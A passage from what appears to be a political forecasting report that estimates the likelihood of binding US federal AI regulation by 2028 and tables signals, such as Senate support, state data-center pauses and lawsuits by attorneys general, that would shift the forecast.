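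If an AI company collapsed and money turned out to be missing, with ordinary savers among the victims, the chance of a binding restriction should rise to about 30 percent, though the rules might deal with finance more than with AI. After FTX went bankrupt with customers' money missing, the SEC sued the largest crypto exchanges within seven months, although its leaders already wanted to act.

### What to watch

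Unless the table gives another outcome, the effect is on the chance of a binding federal restriction by December 2028, now 20 percent.

| Sign | Threshold | Change in the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Republican senators | Six publicly support a bill requiring outside tests of AI models | Up to 28%; with thirteen, up to 45% |
| Must-pass bills | Either chamber adds binding AI rules to a defense or spending bill | Up to 35% |
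| Super Intelligence Force | It recommends rules with penalties | Up to 40%; if it recommends only voluntary measures, down to 17% |
| Serious incident | Dozens of deaths, or a regional shutdown of more than a day | Up to 48% |
| Voters' priorities | 10 percent name AI as the country's most important problem; 3 percent did in October 2026 | Up to 25% |
| State pauses | Five more states pause large data centers by the end of 2027 | Up to 22%; the state-level turn has then happened |
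| Attorneys general | Thirty states, led by both parties, sue the same AI developer | Up to 22%; a settlement becomes likely |
| Insurers | Congress passes a federal guarantee for AI losses | Loss of support by 2028 falls from 12% to 9% |
| Presidential candidates | A candidate who promises to halt or strictly limit AI leads a party's primary polls in early 2028 | The 2031 forecast rises from 48% to 58% |
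| Floor votes | Neither chamber votes on binding AI rules by the end of 2027 | The chance for 2028 alone falls from 11% to 6% |

The threshold for presidential candidates is based on an analyst's advice in GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* to watch for a politician who comes to dominate a party through the issue of AI, as Trump did with trade. Senator Bernie Sanders has already called for pausing advanced AI and banning superintelligence, but no leading presidential contender needs to follow him unless voters reward that position.

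A serious incident could cross several thresholds at once, because it would probably shift the positions of Republican senators, voters and the task force within a month. The forecast should then move to the highest single figure in the table, perhaps a few points beyond it. The threshold on floor votes deserves as much attention as the others, because a quiet year produces no headlines and forecasters easily forget to lower their estimates.
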